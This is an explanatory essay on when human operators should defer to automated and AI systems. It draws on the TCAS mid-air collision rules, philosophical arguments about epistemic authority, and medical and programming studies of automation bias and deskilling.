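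The controller did not know that the Boeing was descending. His radar picture updated only every 12 seconds and first showed the descent eight seconds before the collision. The Boeing's crew reported the descent by radio, but he did not hear them. Simulations later showed that the first two advisories would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them.

The rules at the time were contradictory. The Tupolev's manual described keeping a lookout and obeying controllers as the most important ways to avoid a collision, but it also prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS advisory. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets standards for air travel, left pilots free to use their "best judgement". A training letter ICAO sent out in 1997 was clearer, but BFU found that it partly contradicted other ICAO documents.

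Three months after the collision, the BFU recommended that pilots be required to follow TCAS whatever the controller said. In 2003, ICAO changed its procedures to require pilots to follow a TCAS advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and never to manoeuvre the opposite way. They may disregard an advisory if following it would endanger the aircraft, and warnings about a stall, wind shear or the ground take priority.

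EUROCONTROL (2007), the European air traffic organisation, describes a later incident in which a controller's instructions again conflicted with TCAS. Both crews followed TCAS, and the aircraft passed 1,080 feet apart vertically and 1.6 nautical miles apart horizontally.

### Why compulsory deference made sense there

Requiring crews to follow TCAS was defensible mainly because its two advisories only work as a pair. A crew that descends after hearing "climb" is heading for the altitudes to which TCAS is sending the other aircraft. The Boeing's crew followed its advisory and died because the other crew did not. The usual argument for human review when the stakes are high also fails here, because overriding a correct advisory could be as catastrophic as following a wrong one.

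The people who might have overridden TCAS also had worse information. TCAS recalculated the time to closest approach every second, while the controller's picture could be 12 seconds old. The pilots could see the other aircraft's lights but could not judge its altitude or path on a dark night. The BFU concluded that a pilot has "no better basis" for the decision than TCAS. There was also no time to resolve the conflict by asking questions, since the aircraft collided about 35 seconds after the advisories.

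Following TCAS was a better policy than letting each crew choose between it and the controller, even though the system was imperfect. The version on board did not reverse its advisories after the Tupolev descended. Engineers had already developed a modification that would have done so, and simulations indicated that this would have kept the aircraft apart if the Boeing's crew had followed the new advisory.

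Most uses of AI lack some of these features. A doctor who overrides a machine's diagnosis doesn't endanger another patient whose doctor accepted one. The doctor can often order another test, and may know something about the patient that the machine does not. The case for compulsory deference is weaker in such settings, even if the machine is more accurate than the doctor on average.

### Letting an authority's view replace one's own

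Philosophers have debated a similar rule for beliefs. Drawing on Joseph Raz's theory of authority, Linda Zagzebski argues for pre-emption, the position that an authority's view should replace a person's own reasons on a question, not just be added to them. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, explains the main argument for it, which is based on track records. If an authority is reliably better than you at reaching the truth, mixing your own judgment into its verdicts will tend to make you less accurate.

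Suppose a machine answers yes-or-no questions correctly 95% of the time and a person 70% of the time, and that they make their errors independently. They will disagree on 32% of questions, and the machine will be right in 89% of those disagreements. If the person always defers to the machine, they will be right 95% of the time, but their accuracy falls to 90% if they keep their own answer in one disagreement out of five, chosen at random.

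But a person can take their own opinion into account without acting on it so often. If they weigh the two opinions correctly, they will still accept the machine's answer in every one of these disagreements, but with 89% confidence instead of the 95% they would have if they ignored their own view. This difference matters if, for example, a hospital orders a further test whenever confidence falls below 90%. There is no difference for someone whose answers are no better than guesses, because their opinion adds no information. The debate therefore matters most for people who know something about the subject, but less than the machine.

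Jennifer Lackey objects that pre-emption can trap people in irrational or corrupt communities. People who have learned to set aside their own reasons whenever an authority speaks will find it hard to notice that the authority is bad. A defender can correctly reply that the rule applies only to reliable authorities, but the followers of a bad authority also believe that theirs is reliable, and they need some independent evidence to find out otherwise.

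Lange thinks AI makes such problems worse. He argues that AI systems lack the clear signs of failure that human experts may show, such as hesitating or contradicting themselves. A system's general success may also lead users to assume that it has considered everything they know. A patient might then fail to mention an allergy that would change the advice.

His alternative is to defer by default, but to withhold or reconsider deference under four conditions:

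- The question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- The user has relevant information that the system probably did not consider.

This gives weight to the patient's allergy but none to a vague feeling that the machine is wrong. It is still close to pre-emption, since users defer when none of the conditions holds. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, defends a similar position, a limited version of pre-emption that allows rational disagreement with authorities in a small range of cases.

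The conditions are hard for a non-expert to apply alone. Patients know their own allergies and can find out whether a doctor disagrees with a chatbot, but they usually depend on other people's published tests to learn where a system is unreliable.

The Tupolev's crew faced the third condition when the controller contradicted TCAS. To apply it properly, they would have had to know how old his radar picture was and judge whether he was about as reliable as TCAS, within about half a minute. ICAO's rule spares pilots that judgement by ranking the two sources in advance. Where time is short, people with the relevant knowledge need to decide beforehand when operators should defer.

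### Whether an AI can be an authority

Some philosophers doubt that an AI can be an authority in the relevant sense. On some accounts, an authority must have beliefs and be able to give reasons for its judgments. Lange thinks an authority need only be in a better position to provide reliable information, so some AI systems qualify. Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024) disagree. In *Experts or Authorities?*, they argue that AI systems cannot have genuine expertise, drawing on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge through the knower's intellectual abilities and character. According to IBME's summary of the paper, *New Publication*, AI can have only a weak form of authority in certain contexts.

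Ferrario and colleagues oppose the idea that people are obliged to rely on an AI because its predictions are very accurate. But their conclusion about expertise does not settle whether following the machine is the better policy. The formula for review depends on how often the machine and the operator are right, not on whether the machine has beliefs or intellectual virtues. Pilots have a duty to follow TCAS, although nobody considers it an expert. This duty comes from a rule that people adopted after examining how the system performs and what happens when crews ignore it.

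Lange thinks that few current AI systems meet the requirements for authority. A system would need sustained accuracy in its field, ongoing checks on its reliability, and a way for users to tell when to stop deferring. He thinks narrow medical imaging systems can come close if they have passed rigorous clinical validation and give clinicians a way to question anomalous results.

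## Experiments on whether expertise protects against wrong advice

An operator with domain expertise should reject more of a machine's wrong outputs than one without it. Most experiments that test this come from medicine, where researchers can deliberately give doctors wrong advice and count how many follow it. The experts usually did better than the non-experts, but they still accepted a large share of the wrong advice.

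### Radiologists with a faulty aid

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to give each of 50 mammograms a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists saw suggestions that appeared to come from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

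| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups did almost equally well. When a suggestion was wrong, the most experienced group was right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still got over half of these mammograms wrong. The radiologists in the most experienced group had more than 15 years of experience on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, which published the study. In it, Dratsch said he had expected wrong suggestions to sway less experienced radiologists, but was surprised that they swayed this group too.

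Nobody in the experiment rated mammograms without suggestions, so we can't tell how many of the errors the suggestions caused. Some of the 12 mammograms may have been hard to rate anyway, although this is unlikely to explain a fall of 60 percentage points. The figure for the most experienced group comes from only five people. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) adds that 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is a far higher error rate than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the ratings.

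*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compared how nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. They were looking for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst. Of the scans on which the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without AI but only 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced readers. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

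One of the false alarms marked an infundibulum, a funnel-shaped widening where a small branch leaves an artery. An infundibulum can look like an aneurysm, but a reader who knows the difference can dismiss the alarm by looking closely at the marked spot. This is probably the easiest kind of wrong advice for an expert to reject, because the evidence against it is exactly where the machine directs the reader to look.

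A machine that misses something gives no such help. Sánchez describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, the median share that readers detected fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The readers knew enough to find most of these cancers, but often missed them when they used an AI that had not marked them, which in the terms used for pilots is an error of omission. Although the study was small and deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong, the fall in detection was large.

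### Doctors outside their specialty

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, compared 138 radiologists with 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each doctor diagnosed eight cases accompanied by written advice, which was wrong in two. Human experts produced all the advice, but some participants were told it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

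| Correct diagnoses in the two cases with wrong advice | Radiologists | Other doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 28.3% | 17.3% |
| One | 44.2% | 40.9% |
| Neither | 27.5% | 41.7% |

These figures imply that radiologists diagnosed about 50% of cases correctly when the advice was wrong, and the other doctors about 38%. Radiologists were also more accurate when the advice was right. They did 40.1% better with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other doctors did 37.5% better. Expertise therefore made the radiologists better at reading X-rays overall, but wrong advice seems to have reduced their accuracy about as much as it reduced the other doctors' accuracy.

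Gaube and colleagues conclude that doctors vary widely in how susceptible they are to wrong advice. But each doctor saw only two cases with wrong advice, so luck could produce much of this variation. If every radiologist had an even chance of getting each of these cases right, a quarter would get both right and a quarter would get neither, which is close to what happened.

The wrong advice was especially harmful in two cases where the disease was in a place that readers of X-rays often overlook, such as behind the heart or at the top of a lung. A doctor who knows to check those places is better protected against advice that ignores them. But this knowledge is specific, and a doctor who is good at reading X-rays in general may not apply it every time.

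Radiologists rated the same advice as lower in quality when they believed it came from an AI, but they followed it just as often.

*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports a similar gap between doubt and action. The study gave 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 short cases each, with an AI recommendation that was wrong in 11 of them. Participants reported trusting the wrong recommendations less than the right ones, but still accepted half of the wrong ones and rejected about 16% of the right ones. They learned after every case whether the recommendation had been correct, so they had good reason to become suspicious of a system that was wrong more often than right.

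The true acceptance rate may have been higher, because Choudhury and colleagues counted 50 missing answers as rejections. They also relied on participants to report whether they were nurses or physicians. This experiment and the one by Gaube and colleagues both took place online, where people may take less care than they would with a patient.

### Errors in a chatbot's advice

Doctors reading an image can check the advice against the image itself. A chatbot's advice on a complicated case is often harder to check, because the doctor has to weigh symptoms, test results and medical knowledge all at once.

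In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested this with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All of the physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary medical references. Half of the physicians got the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

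Three physicians who did not know each participant's group scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. The group given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and the group given advice with errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

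*Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026), a physician's newsletter article, instead gives the two groups' accuracy as 90% and 76%. Those figures are for a secondary outcome, whether each physician's first choice of diagnosis was correct.

Both sets of averages understate the effect of the wrong advice, because they include the three cases where both groups saw unaltered advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the inserted errors lowered the share of correct first choices by nearly 29 percentage points in the other three. Some participants also never saw the errors, because only about 70% consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

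The trial compared physicians who received wrong advice with physicians who received right advice. Part of the difference could be due to the help that right advice gave, and the trial had no group without AI to show how much. It also did not compare physicians with different amounts of medical expertise. It shows that qualified doctors with some training in AI can still follow serious errors, but not how much worse a layperson would have done.

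In another experiment, which Ashoo describes, junior clinicians tried to find hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) in medical information from GPT-4o. They found 15.8% of the hallucinations, and 13% of the clinicians found none. They did no better when an error would have been more dangerous. Because the experiment used simulated encounters and junior staff, its results may not apply to senior doctors.

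Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, tested 111 novice medical students, including a group that saw no AI explanations. Students who saw misleading explanations made less accurate diagnoses than this group, while correct explanations brought no significant improvement. The students' confidence was also no guide to whether their answers were right.

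Both groups of doctors in the X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues were more confident when their diagnosis was right. The two experiments used different tasks, so the contrast only suggests a possible benefit of expertise. Someone who tends to be less confident when they are wrong can ask for a second opinion on those cases, even if they can't say what is wrong.

Ashoo suggests a reason doctors struggle with this kind of advice. He divides checking a chatbot's answer into three steps. First, the doctor confirms that the cited sources exist and contain what the model attributes to them. Second, the doctor checks that the model has interpreted them correctly. Third, the doctor decides whether the conclusion follows from the evidence and suits the patient. Anyone with access to the sources can do much of the first step, but the third requires the doctor to repeat most of the diagnosis,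 which removes the main reason for consulting the model.

Sánchez similarly hypothesises that doctors may benefit from AI that marks a spot on an image because they can check the spot quickly, whereas checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes about as much reasoning as reaching one. No trial he reviewed had tested this directly, but it fits the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which people caught more errors when checking took little effort.

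### Noticing that a system has failed

People may also expect experts who supervise a machine to notice when it malfunctions. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026) tested this with physicians who used an AI to help classify heart sounds. The experiment had 48 physicians, according to Neely's commentary on it, *A human in the loop is not a control* (2026). The researchers reduced the AI's accuracy from 90% to 60%, then to 50%, then to 0%.

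The physicians' own accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six physicians (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the AI had got worse, while 37.5% said so when the researchers asked directly.

Every output in the last stage was wrong, so the physicians' accuracy of 58% means that they correctly overrode the machine more often than not, though Neely stresses that they failed to do so reliably. How impressive this is depends on how many answers they could choose from, since guessing between two would give 50%. The physicians rejected many of the individual outputs but mostly failed to conclude that the system had broken down.

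The heart-sound paper points out that a doctor can disagree with a machine on one patient after another and treat each disagreement as a difficult case, while the pattern is easier to see in records of thousands of decisions. It suggests that hospitals and developers should share responsibility for detecting malfunctions. The experiment itself tested only one skill and an unusually abrupt failure, and 38% of the physicians were still in training.

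In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians more explicit evidence that an AI was wrong. In their first experiment, 105 physicians decided whether to give a new drug to each of 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as barely sensitive. After each decision, the physicians saw whether the patient recovered. The classification was worthless, since in both categories 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

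On average, the physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients in the high-sensitivity category and 56% of those in the low-sensitivity category. Each physician left about 13 low-sensitivity patients untreated, six or seven of whom did not recover but would have with the drug.

The physicians then rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both categories, because the drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points. They gave it 69.5 for high-sensitivity patients and 51 for low-sensitivity patients. Because they had followed the classification, each physician saw only about three untreated high-sensitivity patients, too few to show how such patients do without the drug.

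In the second experiment, another 118 physicians tested a drug that did nothing. This time, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they received it. The physicians rated the drug at 47 for low-sensitivity patients and 68 for high-sensitivity patients, when the correct rating was 0 for both. A lack of evidence can't explain these ratings, because the physicians treated 37% of the low-sensitivity patients and so saw plenty of treated and untreated cases.

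An earlier study by Vinas and colleagues found the same pattern among members of the public, so medical training does not seem to make people much better at learning from such evidence. Because the disease was invented, the physicians could not use what they knew about real ones. Vinas and colleagues also concede that relying on the classification may have been reasonable, because doctors normally work with validated systems. That might excuse the physicians' early decisions, but it is a weaker excuse for their final ratings, which they gave after seeing 60 outcomes.

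### When experts reject right advice

Experts can also reject correct advice. In *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) tested doctors on videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Four experts and 18 non-experts judged the videos with and without an AI that marked suspicious areas. The study reports that experts were significantly more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct judgment even though the AI agreed with it.

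The published counts make it possible to see how often each group changed its mind.

| Judgment without AI | AI's output | What the doctors did | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Changed to the wrong answer | 6 of 457 (1.3%) | 5 of 183 (2.7%) |
| Wrong | Right | Changed to the right answer | 70 of 183 (38%) | 16 of 57 (28%) |
| Right | Wrong | Changed to the wrong answer | 15 of 52 (29%) | 5 of 18 (28%) |

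The finding about experts comes from five decisions by four people, compared with six decisions by the non-experts, which is too few to conclude much about experts in general. Roser and colleagues suggest that experts may dislike taking advice from an algorithm. A doctor who changes a correct answer that the AI supports might also have had second thoughts about a difficult video.

There is more data on cases where the doctors had been wrong and the AI was right. The non-experts accepted the correction somewhat more often than the experts, but both groups accepted it less than half the time. When asked later why they had disregarded the AI, doctors often could not give a specific reason, and some said that it "did not feel right".

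When the AI was wrong, experts and non-experts abandoned a correct judgment about equally often. Expertise gave no visible protection, although 18 decisions are too few to rule out a moderate benefit. The groups also differed less in experience than their names suggest, since the experts had treated 33 cases on average over their careers and the non-experts 19. The experts' accuracy was 71% without AI and 74% with it, while the non-experts' was 68% and 75%. The AI was right in 85% of these cases, so both groups would have been right more often if they had always followed it.

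Sánchez describes a similar result for written cases. Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 physicians to work with or without access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%. The physicians may have asked the model the wrong questions, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test these explanations.

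These results suggest that being harder to persuade does not necessarily make experts safer supervisors. Someone who gives little weight to the machine's advice will resist many of its errors, but will also correct fewer of their own.

### Training, deciding first and warnings

Researchers have tested several ways of helping doctors resist wrong advice. The simplest is to teach them about AI. Sánchez points out that the Pakistani trial can't support Ashoo's claim that such training made no difference, because every participant had received it. The trial does show that doctors were still prone to error after 20 hours of training.

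The trial also casts some doubt on Gaube and colleagues' suggestion that doctors might rely on AI less if they saw its advice only when they asked for it. The physicians in Pakistan were free to ignore ChatGPT, and its errors still did considerable harm. But the trial had no group that received the advice automatically, so the harm might have been greater without this choice.

Another method, a form of what psychologists call cognitive forcing, is to make operators record their own answer before they see the machine's. The idea is that people who see the machine's answer first will look mainly for evidence that supports it, while those who have already committed to their own will notice a disagreement and investigate it.

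Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which both physicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI's recommendation when they saw it before making their own judgment. Physicians deferred especially strongly when they saw the AI's explanation first. DHInsights (2026), a trade publication, describes what appears to be the same experiment, in which primary care physicians and laypeople diagnosed skin lesions from images.

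In the heart-sound experiment, however, deciding before seeing the AI's answer did not improve the physicians' performance. According to Neely, those who decided first were right 52% of the time in the final stage, when the AI was always wrong, compared with 65% for those who saw its answer first. One would expect an independent judgment to help most at that stage. The difference may be due to chance, since the experiment had only 48 physicians divided between two groups.

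The endoscopy study also shows that deciding before seeing the AI's advice is far from a complete defence. The doctors had first judged the videos without AI, but they gave up 20 of their 70 correct judgments when the AI was wrong.

These findings are compatible, because people can defer less without being right more often. Recording an answer first may well make people keep it. Whether this helps depends on how good the answer is, so the method has least to offer operators without domain expertise, whose first answer may be little better than a guess. According to the heart-sound paper, the method may still be useful because regular practice at making independent judgments may help doctors keep their diagnostic skills.

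The most encouraging result concerns warnings about particular cases. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave six cases to 72 physicians who had AI training, along with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. Each displayed rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families.

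The group with warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be anywhere from slight to substantial. Because the trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, it can't show which of them helped.

Qazi and colleagues call this a behavioural nudge, meaning a change in how people see their options that leaves them free to choose. But the traffic light also gave the physicians new information about whether the advice was right, because it was in effect a second opinion from three other machines. Goldman's formula implies that such an opinion is valuable only if the other machines would avoid the first one's mistakes.

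The trial favoured the method because the researchers had inserted the errors themselves, so the three models had no particular reason to share them. The models might well have shared a mistake that ChatGPT made on its own, and shown a green light. A fairer test would use mistakes of that kind.

An operator can understand a traffic light without medical knowledge, which is one advantage it has over training and over deciding first. The physicians could re-examine a case after a warning, but they may have needed their expertise to find the right diagnosis. A layperson who saw a red light would know only to ask someone else, but that could still prevent a serious mistake.

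### What expertise buys

Experts do not consistently gain more from AI than other clinicians do. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), a review, found nine studies in which AI improved the performance of experts and non-experts by similar amounts. Non-experts gained more in six studies, and experts gained more in two. Non-experts may gain more because they have more errors to correct. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, for example, the radiologists were already accurate on most cases, so advice had little room to help them.

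Expertise should matter most when the advice is wrong, and the results of Dratsch and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much it helps. By the condition for useful review given earlier, inexperienced radiologists who responded as they did in that experiment would improve on the machine only if it was right less than about 49% of the time. For very experienced radiologists, the limit is about 72%. Expertise therefore makes review worthwhile for a much wider range of machines, but not for one that is right 90% of the time. Both limits assume that people would respond to a more accurate machine in the same way.

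Expert review could still be worthwhile if it caught the most harmful errors, but none of these experiments measured whether experts are better at catching those. Junior clinicians caught no more hallucinations when the stakes were higher, which is a reason not to assume that experts are better at catching the most harmful errors.

Expertise gives only narrow protection against wrong advice. It protects best when the operator can see and interpret the evidence against the advice, as with the false alarms on brain scans. It protects much less when the machine fails to flag a cancer, when checking the advice means repeating the whole diagnosis, or when the only sign of trouble is a pattern across many cases. In those situations, an expert has some of the same difficulties as a layperson.

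A qualification is therefore weak evidence that someone will catch a particular machine's errors. Neely proposes that organisations mix known errors into the outputs their reviewers see and count how many the reviewers catch. This would test reviewers on the system and the kinds of case they handle. Each reviewer would need to see many more than two planted errors for the test to distinguish skill from luck.

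## How relying on a machine erodes the skill needed to check it

Experts who can catch a machine's errors usually learned how by doing the same work without it. Once the machine takes over that work, they practise less and may gradually lose the skill they need to check its output. Researchers call this loss deskilling.

### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the problem in industrial plants where a computer controls the process and an operator takes over when something goes wrong. Designers automate every task they can, which leaves the operator to watch the computer and handle the rest, mostly rare and abnormal situations. But the operator no longer does the routine work that used to prepare people for them.

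Manual skill fades without use. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, making the output swing around the target. An experienced operator who has only monitored the process for a long time may perform like a beginner, and may be unable to tell whether a fault in the plant or their own clumsy control is causing the swings. Operators usually take over because something is already wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

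Knowledge fades too, because people recall most easily what they use often. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to respond to a sudden alarm can't prepare this way.

Experiments have shown that even highly motivated people cannot monitor effectively for a rare event for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm can do the monitoring, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. A deeper problem is that companies install the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then ask the operator to judge whether its decisions are acceptable, which Bainbridge calls an impossible task.

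She also warned that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. The most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

The loss of Air France Flight 447 on 1 June 2009 is a well-known example of a sudden handover from autopilot to crew. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice blocked its airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The copilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. It hit the Atlantic about four and a half minutes after the handover, killing all 228 people aboard. French investigators found that the copilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings. They may therefore never have learned the necessary skill, rather than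 having lost it.

Deskilling can also turn useful review into harmful review. In the earlier invented example, the expert raised a machine's accuracy from 95% to about 96.5%. Suppose that after some years of mostly approving outputs, the same expert rejects 45% of the wrong ones instead of 60%, rejects 2% of the right ones instead of 1%, and finds the correct replacement 60% of the time instead of 80%. Accuracy after review is then just under 94.5%, below the machine's own 95%. The expert still catches nearly half of the errors, so the hospital or company may not notice that review now lowers accuracy.

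### The Polish endoscopists

The best-known evidence that relying on AI erodes skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and a common measure of their performance is the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. The AI switched on automatically on some days and off on others because the centres were taking part in a randomised trial. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with colonoscopies on AI-free days in the three months after, leaving out the first 100 procedures at each centre. The 19 doctors had each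 performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

| Period | AI | Colonoscopies | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Not installed | 795 | 28.4% |
| After | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After | On | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

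The last row of the table shows that detection with AI was slightly lower than the earlier rate of 28.4%, although the difference was not statistically significant. If the doctors had become worse only at working unaided, it should have been higher, since AI raised detection by about 8 points on average in previous trials. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have looked less carefully whether the AI was on or off.

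The patients may have differed because Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers did not know why the doctor had ordered the procedure for over a third of the patients in the main comparison. They also had no data on how long doctors spent looking, so they could not tell whether the doctors had hurried. The two centres with the highest initial detection rates had the largest falls, which may partly be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Sánchez suggests seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

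Even if the AI caused the fall, forgetting may not be the reason. Budzyń and colleagues argue that factors other than AI were unlikely to change the skills of such experienced doctors much over a few months. By the same argument, it would be surprising if AI destroyed those skills so quickly. They suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. That would be a lapse of attention, which should be easier to reverse than a loss of knowledge.

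The fall also did not extend to the most dangerous growths. The doctors found advanced adenomas at almost the same rate before and after the AI arrived, and found six cancers before and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out harm.

### Later studies in Norway and Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested whether any loss of skill lasts after the AI is removed. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which they found at least one polyp measuring 5 millimetres or more.

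| Doctors | Before | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio between the two phases was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). A lasting fall as large as the one in Poland (odds ratio 0.69) therefore looks unlikely, although the two studies counted different kinds of growth.

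Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and suggest that the effect may be temporary. But the experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may have paid it little attention and had little reason to lose skill. The inexperienced doctors benefited from AI, but they also gained well over a year of ordinary experience during the trial, which could have hidden some deskilling. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

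A Japanese study resembled the Polish one more closely, because the doctors alternated between rooms with and without AI. Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at a single hospital and found no decline in detection when doctors worked without AI. If alternating were enough to lower doctors' unaided performance, their detection rate should have fallen at this hospital too.

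Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed a more worrying pattern in the Japanese data, in which doctors had found about twice as many invasive cancers without AI as with it. This could mean that the AI drew their attention to trivial growths. In their *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers answer that the numbers were small (31 cancers without AI and 16 with it) and that the patients probably differed in unmeasured ways. They also accept that studies of deskilling have differed too much to allow a firm conclusion. The Polish result is a reason to monitor doctors' unaided performance, but nobody has shown that AI causes experienced endoscopists to lose their skill permanently.

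### Never learning the skill

Skill losses may be clearer over longer periods. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila of accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When the system was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

Those accountants once had the skill, but someone who starts work with the machine may never acquire it. Medical student Simar Bajaj and surgeon Joseph Sakran consider this the greater danger. According to 凤凰网's *专家警示医学生过度依赖AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on their Guardian article, they argue that doctors who forget how to reason may relearn it, but those who never learned may not be able to. Trainees used to struggle to list possible diagnoses and then learn from what they had missed, but now they can ask a chatbot for a nearly perfect list.

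Most of the experiments on this question come from programming. Lenharo describes a trial by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers completed a coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the engineers who had used AI scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The AI group did especially badly on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill they would need to check an AI's work.

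Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, found a similar pattern among 55 students who were new to programming. Students with ChatGPT scored 89% on the coding tasks, while those who could only search the web scored 69%. Two days later, the ChatGPT group answered 39% of questions about the tasks correctly, and the web-search group answered 52%. The questions tested what students remembered of these tasks and some general concepts, so the result doesn't show that the ChatGPT group had become worse programmers.

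*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) is less discouraging. It combined ten studies of programming students and found no significant effect on exam results (g = 0.14, 95% confidence interval −0.18 to 0.47). However, students in three of the studies could use AI during the exam. Those exams measured what the students could do with AI, so their results are weak evidence of whether the students could check it.

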